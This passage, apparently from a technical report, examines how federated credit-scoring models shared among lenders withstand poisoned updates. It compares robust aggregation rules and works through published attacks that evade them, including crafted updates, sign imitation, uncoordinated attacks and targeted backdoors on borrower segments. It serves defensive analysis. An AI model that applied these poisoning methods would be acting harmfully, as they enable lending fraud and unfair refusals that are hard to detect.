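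In the example, the honest updates average 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.0115. If these are the true values, the condition holds for one or two attackers and narrowly fails for three. It also tends to fail late in training, when honest updates shrink towards zero but still vary from lender to lender. *Fall of Empires* (2019) exploits this weakness. Fang and colleagues used crafted updates that were close to honest ones to raise Krum's error rate on handwritten digits from 11% to 75%.

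Krum's computing time grows with n²(d + log n). This matters for thousands of phones but not for ten lenders, where the server compares only 45 pairs of updates. Small federations can even use a method that Blanchard and colleagues rejected as too slow, which examines every possible group of n − f updates and keeps the one whose members lie closest together. For ten lenders with f set to 2, there are only 45 such groups.

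Krum uses only one lender's update, so it wastes what the others learned in that round. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the m lowest-scoring updates. With m set to 9, it drops the −5.90 update and returns the honest average of 0.10. Practitioners generally prefer it to Krum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

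Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by the farthest its result can be from the average of the honest updates, relative to their spread. With one attacker among ten, their bounds put this error at 0.9 to 2.6 standard deviations for Krum and 0.7 to 1.6 for multi-Krum with m set to 9. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that multi-Krum is better, but the experiments Bareilles and colleagues cite also favour it.

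### Geometric median and Bulyan

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates, while the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances. Because the geometric median doesn't square the distances, every update pulls on it with equal force, so an update of −5.90 pulls no harder than one of −0.10 would. For a single coefficient, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 0.10 in the example.

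The two medians can differ when there are several coefficients. Suppose three lenders each want to raise a different one of three coefficients by 0.3. The coordinate-wise median leaves every coefficient unchanged, because two lenders send zero for each. The geometric median raises each by 0.1, the same as the plain average.

According to *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), the geometric median needs n ≥ 2f + 1 and is hard to compute exactly. In practice, the server approximates it iteratively, which is quick for ten lenders. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2018) studied a variant that first averages the updates within groups of participants. This reduces noise, but Yin and colleagues object that it fails if every group contains an attacker. With ten lenders in five pairs, three attackers in different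 pairs are enough to control most of the pairs.

Rules that compare whole updates, such as Krum, can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose honest lenders' values for each of a network's 10,000 parameters have a standard deviation of 0.01. Two honest updates are then typically about 1.4 apart. An update that matches the honest average except for a shift of 1.0 in one parameter is no further from the honest updates than they are from each other. In a logistic regression with 20 coefficients, the same method can shift one coefficient by only about 0.045.

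*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* introduced Bulyan to close this gap. Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates. Then, for each coefficient, it averages the selected values closest to their median. An update with one extreme coefficient may get through the selection, but the averaging step excludes the extreme value.

Published versions differ in how many updates they select. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) selects n − 2f − 2 updates and averages n − 4f − 2 values, which is six updates and four values for ten lenders and one attacker. The result in the example is then 0.0975 or 0.1025, depending on how the server breaks ties. Fang and colleagues describe a version that selects up to eight updates and averages up to six values.

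Fang and colleagues criticise Bulyan as slow because it runs Krum many times per round. For ten lenders, a more serious drawback is that it requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it needs seven lenders to withstand one attacker and eleven to withstand two.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping limits the length, or norm, of each update before the server averages them. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The server multiplies any update longer than a cap C by C divided by the update's length, which shortens it but keeps its direction. A single lender can then move the average by at most C times that lender's weight, although several attackers can combine their contributions. Clipping adds negligible computation.

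With a cap of 0.15, the server clips the crafted update from −5.90 to −0.15 and leaves the honest updates unchanged. The average update is then 0.075, which raises the coefficient to 0.875 and puts the borrower's PD at 22.3%, so the lenders refuse the loan. Clipping therefore prevents the attacker from replacing the model in one round.

However, an attacker that stays within the cap can continue for many rounds. Suppose each honest lender sends a tenth of the remaining gap between the current coefficient and its best value. With nine honest lenders and one attacker that always sends −0.15, the updates cancel out when the gap is about 0.17, and the coefficient stays that far below its best value for as long as the attack lasts. A cap that falls as honest updates shrink reduces the gap, but a cap that is too low slows honest training.

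A simple cap on the size of each update held up well in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests with very few hostile phones. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, clipping updates and adding random noise only partly stopped model replacement and made the model less accurate on its main task. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that attackers can also adapt model replacement to stay within a norm limit.

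Rules based on distance or length need features on comparable scales. If one coefficient applies to income in euros and another to the number of missed payments, their changes can differ by a factor of thousands. The larger changes then dominate every distance, so an attacker can manipulate the smaller ones almost unnoticed. Standardising the features, as in the example, largely solves this.

None of these rules works under secure aggregation, because they all require the server to see each update. The lenders could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but a dishonest lender would skip that step unless it had to prove it had complied.

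### How many hostile lenders each rule tolerates

The table lists the largest number of hostile lenders that meets each rule's requirement. The last column shows the combined update in the ten-lender example, where the honest average is 0.10.

| Rule | Requirement | Tolerated among 5 | Tolerated among 10 | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Every lender is honest | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
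| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2, with at least f values cut at each end | 2 | 4 | 0.0975 |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Geometric median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.0975 or 0.1025 |
| Norm clipping | No threshold; limits each lender's pull | No fixed number | No fixed number | 0.075 with a cap of 0.15 |

The figures for Krum apply to the original rule. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour in each score and prove a bound that requires only n > 2f. With this change, Krum and multi-Krum tolerate as many hostile lenders as the median does.

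No rule can withstand an attack if half or more of the participants are hostile. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with two camps of equal size, one with data that point to −1 and the other to +1. If either camp might be the hostile one, the server would have to return a value close to both −1 and +1, which is impossible.

Protection also weakens well before that limit. Bareilles and colleagues show that, with f attackers among n lenders, every rule will in some cases miss the average of the honest updates by at least √(f/(n − 2f)) times their standard deviation. For ten lenders, this bound is 0.35 standard deviations with one attacker, 0.58 with two, 0.87 with three and 1.41 with four.

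How much this matters depends on how similar the lenders are. In the example, the honest updates have a standard deviation of about 0.0115, so with two attackers the unavoidable error would be less than 0.01. If the standard deviation were 0.20, the error would be about 0.12, which is larger than the honest step of 0.10.

A federation that plans for two hostile lenders out of ten can rule out Bulyan. The trimmed mean is a reasonable first choice for a logistic regression among similar lenders. After dropping the two highest and two lowest values for each coefficient, it still averages the other six, and its proof applies to small federations. If the lenders can't agree on how many hostile lenders to plan for, the median is safer, as long as each update covers enough defaults.

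In a federation of five lenders, a trimmed mean that cuts two values at each end leaves only the median, and Krum tolerates only one hostile lender.

### Weighting by the number of loans

Federated averaging weights lenders by their number of loans, for a good statistical reason. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) explains that the error on the pooled data equals the average of the participants' errors, weighted by sample size. With equal weights, the model would fit the average lender instead of the average borrower.

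However, a hostile lender can overstate its loan count. Suppose each of the ten lenders has 10,000 loans and the attacker reports 90,000. The other nine have 90,000 in total, so the attacker gets half the weight. To bring the average down to −0.50, it can send −1.10 instead of −5.90. The false count also makes clipping less effective, because the attacker can pull the average by half the cap instead of a tenth.

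The median, trimmed mean and Krum in their usual forms count every lender equally, so a lender gains nothing by reporting a false loan count. But they also ignore real differences in size. In the Imperial College study's most unequal setting, the large lender had about 36 times as much data as each of the nine small ones. If all of them drew borrowers from the same population, a small lender's update would be about six times as noisy as the large lender's, yet the nine small lenders would outvote the large one.

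A weighted median would weight each lender's update by its number of loans, but any lender with more than half the loans would then determine the result alone. The lender with 80% of the data would control the model, and the median would not protect the other lenders from it.

Lenders could compromise by capping each lender's weight at, say, 20% and checking reported loan counts against an outside record. A credit bureau often knows roughly how many loans a lender has. The check wouldn't show whether the lender had trained on those loans, but it would expose a lender that had 10,000 loans and reported 90,000.

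### What robust rules cost unusual lenders

Robust rules also limit the influence of honest lenders whose borrowers are unusual. The proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean largely leave out this problem because they assume that all honest participants draw data from the same population.

Suppose the tenth lender in the example is honest and serves farmers, for whom a high debt ratio is much more dangerous. It sends 0.40. A plain average would give 0.13, but the median and Krum give 0.10, and the trimmed mean with one cut at each end gives 0.1025. Under these three rules, the farmers' lender has almost no effect on the model, just like the attacker that sent −5.90.

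The problem is even worse for a feature that matters to only one lender. Suppose the model has an indicator for income that arrives once a year, and only the farmers' lender has such borrowers. The indicator is zero for all the other lenders' customers, so those lenders' updates to its coefficient are also zero. If the farmers' lender sends 0.50, a plain average raises the coefficient by 0.05. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum leave it at zero in this round and every later one, so the model never learns how seasonal income affects default, however many loans the farmers' lender has.

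Krum can discard the updates of even a large minority of honest lenders. In a case that Bareilles and colleagues use to derive one of their bounds, four honest lenders send 1, five honest lenders send 0, and a hostile lender simply copies the larger group by sending 0. Krum returns 0, although the honest average is 0.44.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider this a basic conflict. Federated learning is meant to benefit from participants with unusual data, so the server should accept updates that differ greatly from the rest. They add that median-type rules greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differ. A logistic regression may lose less accuracy, but the seasonal-income example shows that a simple model can lose some too.

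Norm clipping is gentler on unusual lenders because it shortens their updates but keeps their direction. In the seasonal-income example, if the update changed only that coefficient, a cap of 0.15 would still let the coefficient rise by 0.015 per round. The farmers' lender could eventually teach the model about its borrowers, though it would need more rounds. A server with its own trusted data could also judge updates by something other than their similarity to the majority, as FLTrust does.

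Lenders could also keep rare features out of the global model and let each lender that has them fit those coefficients itself. Whichever rule they choose, the server should record how often it drops or scales down each lender's updates. A lender whose updates almost never affect the global model may be hostile, or its customers may differ so much from other lenders' customers that the model fits them poorly.

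## How crafted updates pass the standard rules

The crafted update of −5.90 was easy to deal with because no honest lender had sent anything like it. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all ignore values far from the rest. A hostile lender can instead send a value that an honest lender might have sent. Any limit tight enough to exclude that value would exclude honest lenders too. The value still does harm because honest lenders' deviations from the average mostly cancel out, while hostile lenders can all deviate in the same direction.

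### Three hostile lenders among twelve

Take the nine honest updates from the earlier example, which run from 0.08 to 0.12 and average 0.10. Three hostile lenders join them, and each sends 0.08, the same as the lowest honest value. The server uses a trimmed mean that cuts three values at each end, the correct setting for three attackers. In sorted order, it has received

0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12

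The trimmed mean drops three of the four values of 0.08 at the low end and 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12 at the high end. The remaining six average 0.0933 instead of 0.10, so the attackers have shrunk the step by about 7%. This happened because the rule discarded three high honest values to match the three low ones. A plain average would have done slightly better here, at 0.095.

If the three attackers had sent −5.90 instead, the result would still have been 0.0933, because the rule would have dropped their updates and the same three high values, leaving the six lowest honest updates. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports the same effect in neural networks, where crafted updates still shift the result even when they are so large that the median or trimmed mean filters them out. Under these rules, sending a moderate value hides the attacker without increasing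 the damage. The server's records show that four lenders sent 0.08, with nothing to distinguish the honest one from the three attackers.

Now make the honest spread ten times wider, so that the nine honest lenders send

−0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30

The nine honest lenders' updates still average 0.10. The three hostile lenders again copy the lowest honest value and send −0.10. The trimmed mean is now 0.0333, so two thirds of the step is lost. The median is 0.05. Krum, set for three attackers, selects 0.00, an honest lender's update that leaves the coefficient unchanged. With only the nine honest updates, it would have selected 0.10. Krum does not select a crafted update in this example, but the three extra values at the lower end change which honest update it selects.

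For the borrower with a standardised debt ratio of 2, an honest round would have raised the PD to 23.1%, while the poisoned trimmed mean raises it to 20.9%. This effect is small compared with that of model replacement, which could rewrite the coefficient in one round, so attackers who poison the trimmed mean depend on repeating the attack across rounds.

### How far repeated shifts can go

The trimmed mean loses 0.0667 per round in the wide example. Over fifty rounds, the coefficient moves by less than the sum of these losses, 3.3, because honest lenders train each round from the damaged model, and their corrections grow as the model gets further from its best value.

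Suppose, as in the clipping example, that the average honest update is a tenth of the gap between the coefficient and its best value. An average honest update of 0.10 then means a gap of 1.0, so the coefficient starts at 0.80 and its best value is 1.80. The coefficient rises until the gap is 0.667, when the average honest update is 0.0667 and the attackers cancel it exactly. The coefficient then stays at 1.13. With the narrow spread, the attackers can cancel only 0.0067 per round, so the coefficient reaches 1.73.

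A borrower whose debt ratio is one standard deviation above average would have a PD of 23.1% under the best coefficient. The narrow attack lowers it to 22.0% and the wide attack to 13.4%. With a cutoff of 15%, only the wide attack changes the decision.

If the wide spread reflects lasting differences between lenders, it is an extreme case, because their best coefficients would range from −0.2 to 3.8. But lenders with the same best coefficient can produce an equally wide spread when each computes its update from a small batch of loans. Larger batches reduce this sampling noise, which narrows the range in which a crafted update can pass.

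The median and a correctly set trimmed mean stay within the range of honest values, so if every honest update moves a coefficient back towards its best value, the combined update does too. The attackers can hold a coefficient only in a region where honest lenders disagree about which way it should move. Once the attackers stop, the coefficient's distance from its best value shrinks by a tenth per round in this example, so 90% of it is gone after 22 rounds.

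### The attacks of 2019 to 2021

Researchers published four families of such attacks in these years. They now serve mostly as benchmarks for newer attacks and defences, but each exposed a different gap in the standard rules.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, measured the attacker's room in standard deviations. The attacker estimates the average and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, and all its participants send the average plus z standard deviations. It wants the largest z at which the crafted value is still likely to be the median. For that, s honest participants must happen to lie beyond the crafted value. With n participants, f of them hostile, the paper sets

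s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f, and then the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 participants are hostile. They need two honest participants whose updates lie beyond theirs, which gives a share of 0.96 and a z of 1.75.

Small federations with few attackers allow a much smaller shift. The same formula gives a z of 0.43 for three hostile lenders among twelve, 0.25 for two among ten, and zero for one among ten. However, the formula applies to attackers who want to capture the median, and the twelve-lender example shows that they can drag a trimmed mean downwards without capturing the median. Against Krum, the attack by Baruch and colleagues needs only one participant to send the crafted update, because Krum copies a single update.

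Attackers using this method don't need to see honest participants' data, as long as their own data resemble everyone else's. The method works only if honest updates vary enough, as the published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* states. When 20% of participants were hostile, it reduced a model's accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

*Fall of Empires* attacked the guarantee behind robust rules, which limits how far the combined update can lie from the honest average. Training makes progress only if the combined update also points in roughly the same direction as the honest average. The test for this is the inner product of the two, which is the sum of their parameter-by-parameter products. If it is negative, the model is moving the wrong way. Near the end of training, the honest average is close to zero, so a combined update can be very near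 it and still point in the opposite direction.

The paper's smallest example has three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two hostile ones, −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, while the honest average is +0.1. According to the paper's theorem, when there is one fewer hostile participant than honest ones, the hostile participants reverse the median, on average, whenever the true step is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values and h is the number of honest participants. For four hostile lenders among nine, this limit is half a standard deviation.

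Krum ignores extreme values, so an attack on it takes the opposite approach. The hostile participants all send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. Their updates are identical, so the distances among them are zero and their Krum scores are low. The proof assumes that honest updates lie close to their average but well apart from each other. Its conditions can't all hold with fewer than 25 participants, 11 of them hostile, so it does not apply to a federation of ten lenders. In the experiments, 25 participants trained on CIFAR-10. From the hundredth pass through the data, either 12 of them attacked the median or 11 attacked Krum, and training failed in both cases. The attackers could see every honest update and made up nearly half of the participants.

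*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* expresses both attacks in one form, in which the attacker sends the honest average plus a multiple of a chosen direction. Baruch and colleagues' attack subtracts one standard deviation from the average, and the reversal attack subtracts 1.1 times the average itself. With the narrow honest updates in the lenders' example, the crafted values are 0.088 and −0.01, and the second stands out because the lowest honest value is 0.08. With the wide spread, they are −0.015 and −0.01, both well inside the honest range.

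Fang and colleagues formulated the attack as an optimisation problem that the attacker solves in each round. The attacker works out which way the global model would have moved without an attack, then chooses crafted updates to push the combined update as far as possible in the opposite direction. The solution depends on the aggregation rule. For a trimmed mean and a single coefficient, the solution is the twelve-lender attack, in which any crafted value at or below the lowest honest one works equally well.

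Fang and colleagues considered attackers who see all honest updates, which gives an upper limit on the damage, and attackers who see only the data and models of the participants they control. An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule can assume one, because updates crafted for one rule also worked against others to varying degrees. The researchers tested the attacks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, tissue images and a table of tumour measurements. Ordinary data poisoning had limited success against the same rules.

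In 2021, Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr replaced the guess about how far to move with an explicit distance limit. Their attacker starts at the average of the honest updates and moves in a fixed direction as far as the limit allows. In the Min-Max version, the crafted update's distance from any honest update may not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. In the Min-Sum version, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. Distance then gives a rule no basis for singling out the crafted update. In the twelve-lender example, both limits give exactly 0.08 with the narrow spread and −0.10 with the wide one.

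### How the older attacks compare

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* compared these attacks with its own, PoisonedFL, on five datasets. Purchase is the dataset most like a loan book. Each record has 600 yes-or-no features, and the model assigns it to one of 100 shopping styles. There were 1,200 genuine participants with 150 training records each, and 240 fake ones, a sixth of the total. The server picked a tenth of all participants in each round. The experimenters gave the older attacks an advantage by giving them access to every genuine update.

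The table gives the percentage of test records the model misclassified. "Small shift" is Baruch and colleagues' attack, and "optimised" is Fang and colleagues'.

| Rule | No attack | Small shift | Min-Sum | Min-Max | Optimised | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.67 | 8.45 | 25.02 | 34.23 | 97.01 | 99.34 |
| Median | 16.73 | 16.07 | 38.21 | 38.80 | 50.22 | 70.50 |
| Trimmed mean | 8.35 | 8.78 | 20.97 | 20.79 | 70.02 | 53.86 |
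| Multi-Krum | 11.09 | 11.87 | 12.77 | 14.56 | 16.78 | 73.59 |
| Norm clipping | 8.26 | 8.97 | 18.97 | 18.43 | 20.75 | 70.72 |

The small-shift attack had almost no effect, even on CIFAR-10, where the trimmed mean's error rose only from 34.68% to 35.22%. The original paper had reported a loss of 50% on that dataset. The optimised attack greatly increased the trimmed mean's error but raised multi-Krum's by less than six points. No rule was the safest against every attack, and a rule's ranking in one paper is a poor guide to its performance in another setting.

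The attackers' knowledge made a large difference. In a separate test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Min-Max raised the median's error from 4.72% to 8.52% when the attackers could see everything, but only to 4.79% when they had to reconstruct training data from the first 40 global models instead of seeing genuine updates. A hostile lender, which has real loans of its own, falls between these cases.

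### Keeping the same direction across rounds

The paper attributes the older attacks' weak results to self-cancellation, in which an attacker that plans each round separately may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. Fang and colleagues' attack against a trimmed mean on MNIST at first reversed direction in only about 10% of parameters per round, and the model's error was high. Later it reversed direction in more than 40% per round, and the model recovered.

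PoisonedFL avoids this by choosing a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeping it throughout. It scales its updates to recent changes in the global model, and makes them smaller when the model stops moving in the chosen direction. The attack needs only the global models. Its aim is to move the model far in an arbitrary direction, because a neural network moved far enough in almost any direction predicts no better than guessing.

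On MNIST, PoisonedFL raised the trimmed mean's error from 2.14% to 88.73% and multi-Krum's from 2.13% to 75.28%. Across nine aggregation methods and five datasets, 29 of the 45 resulting models did about as badly as random guessing or worse. On CIFAR-10, adding fake participants equal to 5% of the number of genuine ones broke every defence tested except multi-Krum and FLAME, another filter.

These results seem to contradict the limit set by honest corrections. One likely reason is that each genuine participant had very little data. On MNIST, 60,000 images divided among 1,200 participants come to 50 each. Updates from so few images are noisy, so honest participants will disagree about the direction of most parameters, which lets a minority keep pushing those parameters. A lender with several thousand loans sends a much steadier update.

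The results also depend on the setting in ways the original paper doesn't show. When *XFED* tested PoisonedFL on MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points under the median, 14 under the trimmed mean and less than 5 under multi-Krum. The number of training rounds may explain part of the difference from the original results. The original experiments ran for thousands of rounds, whereas *XFED* used about 250 in several of its tests. The attack's effect builds up over rounds, so lenders who stop training as soon as the model has settled give it less time to work.

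### Imitating what the filter measures

Another response to the early attacks used the signs of values in an update instead of distances between updates. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) introduced SignGuard, which compares how many values in each update are positive, negative or zero, and also uses similarity measures. A small shift in every parameter may hardly change the distances, but it changes the counts by turning many small positive values negative.

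In the paper's tests on four datasets, with data spread evenly among participants, SignGuard kept accuracy within one percentage point of its unattacked level under the small-shift, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. *XFED*, however, reports that Min-Max lowered accuracy by 25 points on MNIST with the same defence.

*Enhanced model poisoning attack and multi-strategy defense in federated learning* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents ScaleSign, an attack designed for filters of this kind. Its crafted updates imitate the sign counts of honest ones and point in a more typical direction than honest updates do, with little change in size. The attack achieved a success rate of up to 98.23% against SignGuard. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, gives CIFAR-10 as the dataset for that figure.

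Yang and colleagues also built a defence, MSGuard, that combines direction, signs and a spectral method, which looks for patterns across all the updates. Under ScaleSign, it was up to 41.78% more accurate than SignGuard. The same researchers designed ScaleSign, and their result doesn't show that MSGuard would stop an attacker who had studied it. As ScaleSign shows, once it is public what a filter measures, an attacker can design updates to pass those checks too.

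Zeng and colleagues list PoisonedFL and ScaleSign among the threats to federated credit-risk and fraud models. This is an argument by analogy, because PoisonedFL's experiments used images and shopping records but no loans. They also warn that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real financial conditions.

### Attackers who don't coordinate

Most of these attacks rely on hostile participants sharing information and sending matching updates. *XFED*, published in April 2026, describes an attack that needs no such coordination. Each hostile participant trains honestly on its own data, then subtracts a vector that points in the same direction as its update. If that vector is longer than the update, the result points the opposite way. The attacker uses the size of earlier changes in the global model to estimate how much the server will tolerate. It never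 sees another participant's update and doesn't need to know the aggregation rule.

With 20% of participants hostile, the uncoordinated attack did more damage than the older coordinated ones in most tests:

- On pictures of clothing, with 40 participants, it reduced accuracy from about 84% by 18 points under the median, 19 under the trimmed mean and 10 under multi-Krum.
- On CIFAR-10, with 50 participants, accuracy without an attack was 80% to 82%. The losses were 26, 51 and 22 points under the same three rules.
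- On handwritten letters and digits, with 50,000 participants of whom 500 took part in each round, they were 14, 21 and 16 points.

Fang and colleagues' attack is designed to target multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and it sometimes did more damage to them. FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes from its own trusted data, limited the damage from the uncoordinated attack to between 2 and 9 points in these three tests.

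For lenders, this is the closest published model of a single dishonest participant, because such a participant has nobody to coordinate with. It also fits a faulty or compromised software release that reaches several lenders at once, since each copy can act on its own. The tests match lending less closely in other respects. Most of them gave every participant a similar mix of data, and an attacker share of 20% among 40 participants means eight attackers rather than one. On MNIST, a 5% share was enough to break five newer defences, including SignGuard, but *XFED* doesn't claim this for the median, the trimmed mean or multi-Krum.

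### An error that more loans don't remove

Yin and colleagues' guarantees hold only if all lenders draw borrowers from the same population. If the lenders' populations differ, part of the error remains no matter how many loans the lenders have.

Suppose twelve lenders have so many loans that sampling error is negligible. For nine of them, the best coefficient for the debt ratio is 1.0. For the other three, it is 1.6. The server knows that up to three lenders may be hostile. There are two explanations that fit everything it sees:

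- The three lenders at 1.6 are hostile, and the right coefficient is 1.0.
- The three at 1.6 are honest and serve riskier borrowers, while three of the nine at 1.0 are hostile. The honest lenders are then six at 1.0 and three at 1.6, and their average is 1.2.

If the server picks 1.1, it is wrong by 0.1 in either case. Any other choice makes one of the two errors larger. More rounds or larger loan books don't help, because the updates would be the same under either explanation. Doubling the difference between the two groups doubles the unavoidable error to 0.2. If only one lender could be hostile, and only one were at 1.6, the error would fall to 0.03.

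Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved the general result in 2022. They describe heterogeneity by ζ², the average squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their common average. A gradient is the list of slopes of the training error, one for each parameter, and it is zero at the best model. If a share δ of the participants is hostile, then for any training method there are cases in which the squared length of the final model's gradient is at least a constant times

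δζ²

The remaining slope therefore grows in proportion to the differences between lenders and with the square root of the hostile share. Allouah and colleagues showed in 2023 that these differences can also lower the number of attackers a federation can withstand to less than half its members.

A similar limit applies within a single round. For three attackers among twelve, Bareilles and colleagues' bound is 0.71 standard deviations of the honest updates. The trimmed mean in the example lost less, 0.58, which is possible because the bound is for the pattern of honest updates that is worst for the server.

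Experiments only partly support the claim that heterogeneity helps attackers. In the PoisonedFL tests, the older attacks did less damage when participants had similar data, because genuine updates were then more alike and crafted ones had less room to differ from them. PoisonedFL itself reduced the model to guessing at every level of heterogeneity. *XFED* found that its attack reduced accuracy on the Purchase dataset by fewer points as heterogeneity increased, because the unattacked model was already less accurate.

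Lenders can narrow the range of honest updates by agreeing on one definition of default, preparing their data the same way and computing updates from large batches. This leaves attackers less room to hide crafted updates, but differences between borrowers, such as farmers and office workers, will remain.

### Why more parameters help the attacker

Suppose honest values for each of d parameters vary independently, with the same standard deviation σ. The average squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ². Now take a crafted update that lies exactly z standard deviations from the honest average in every parameter. Its average squared distance to an honest update is

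(1 + z²)dσ²

For any z below 1, this is less than 2dσ², so the crafted update is closer to the honest updates than they typically are to each other. Krum and multi-Krum therefore tend to prefer it. Baruch and colleagues explain that even the best honest update will be far from the average in a few of its many parameters, whereas the crafted one is slightly off in all of them.

When a model has few parameters, chance can protect the server from a crafted update. The squared distance between two honest updates has a standard deviation of about 32% of its mean when d is 20, but only 1.4% when d is 10,000. The average squared distance of a crafted update with z = 0.5 from an honest one is 37.5% below that of an honest pair. Among scorecards with 20 coefficients, some honest updates will be closer together than that by chance, but in a network with 10,000 parameters this practically never happens.

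The total length of the crafted shift, z√d standard deviations, also grows with the number of parameters. It is 2.2 standard deviations for the scorecard and 50 for the network. *Cronus* (2019) points out that small disagreements between honest updates on each parameter add up in the same way, so a distance filter has to allow for large distances between them.

### From image networks to a scorecard

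Most of the alarming figures come from neural networks that sort images into ten or more classes. A scorecard has perhaps 20 coefficients and two outcomes, and honest training always moves it towards a single best set of coefficients. *XFED* also tested a regression model, so it offers a useful comparison. The table shows how many points of accuracy each attack removed when 20% of participants were hostile.

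| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Small shift | Optimised | Min-Max | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.98 | 1.08 | 7.43 | 34.13 | 57.24 | 60.12 |
| Median | 94.31 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 8.24 | 10.45 | 12.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.79 | 2.67 | 3.25 | 11.46 | 15.49 | 15.50 |
| Multi-Krum | 96.48 | 2.48 | 12.25 | 5.19 | 0.35 | 10.46 |

A simple model can also be poisoned. The robust rules prevented the collapse seen under plain averaging, but each still lost at least 12 points under the worst attack. However, this model is much larger than a scorecard. Every dataset in *XFED* has more than 500 input features, so a regression on any of them has hundreds of coefficients or more.

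A rough calculation shows what to expect for a scorecard. Suppose each lender has 5,500 loans and a default rate of 8%, as the small lenders did in the Imperial College study, and all of them draw borrowers from the same population. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, sampling error alone gives each lender's own best coefficient a standard deviation of about

1/√(5,500 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.05

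In the twelve-lender example, three attackers held the coefficient about 0.6 standard deviations from its best value, which would be 0.03 here. If they did this to all 20 coefficients, a typical borrower's score z would change by about 0.13, because increases and decreases across features partly cancel. A PD of 12% would become about 13.5%. For a rare borrower whose features all match the attackers' chosen directions, z would change by 0.6 and the PD would become about 20%.

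Under these assumptions, an untargeted attack on similar lenders with ordinary loan books does limited harm. Real differences between lenders could make the harm much greater. If the coefficients that best fit each lender's own borrowers had a standard deviation of 0.5 across lenders instead of 0.05, the same calculation would give an error of 0.3 in each coefficient. An error of that size in just one coefficient would move the PD of a borrower two standard deviations above average on the matching variable from 12% to about 20% or 7%, depending on the error's direction.

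Accuracy in image tests is also a poor guide to lending losses, which depend on how PDs move around the cutoff. The published results should carry more weight for federations that train neural networks with thousands of parameters instead of scorecards, particularly if each member holds few loans.

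## Attacks that favour or harm chosen borrowers

Most of the attacks in the last two sections make the model worse for everyone. A targeted attack should change the output only for chosen applicants, so that nobody investigates. The attacker therefore trains towards the sum of two errors:

(average error on ordinary loans, with their true outcomes) + (average error on the chosen cases, with the outcomes the attacker wants)

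Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and the lenders approve 7,000. The applicants include 200 from one segment, such as people borrowing to start a taxi business, and the honest model approves 40 of them (20%). An attack raises this to 180 (90%). The overall approval rate rises only from 70% to 71.4%, an increase that a slightly different mix of applicants could also cause. If the additional 140 borrowers belong to a fraud ring and each takes €5,000, the lenders lose €700,000.

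An attack that harms a segment is as hard to notice as one that favours it. Suppose the segment contains 200 of 10,000 applicants. If its approval rate falls from 70% to 10%, the lenders refuse 120 more people, but the overall rate drops only from 70% to 68.8%. The error may also last longer than a wrongful approval would, because a bad loan eventually appears in the records as a default, but a lender that refuses a good borrower never learns that she would have repaid.

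### Why the AUC hardly moves

Suppose 800 of the 10,000 applicants would default, including 40 of the 200 in the segment. The AUC then depends on how the model ranks the two applicants in each of the 800 × 9,200 = 7.36 million pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. If the attack lowers z by the same amount for everyone in the segment, the order can change only in pairs with one applicant from the segment and one from outside it, which are about 6.6% of all pairs.

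The changes within that 6.6% partly cancel. The segment's 40 defaulters now look safer than they should, which lowers the AUC, but the 160 who would repay also look safer, which raises it. If scores are roughly bell-shaped and the AUC starts at 0.76, the first effect subtracts about 0.021 and the second adds 0.008, leaving the AUC near 0.75. In a test on 10,000 loans, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the drop would not stand out. Only a comparison of approvals and defaults within the segment would reveal the attack.

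A backdoor can be even harder to find, because testing will not reveal it if no loan in the test data contains the pattern that triggers it.

### One coefficient for a segment, a hidden rule for a pattern

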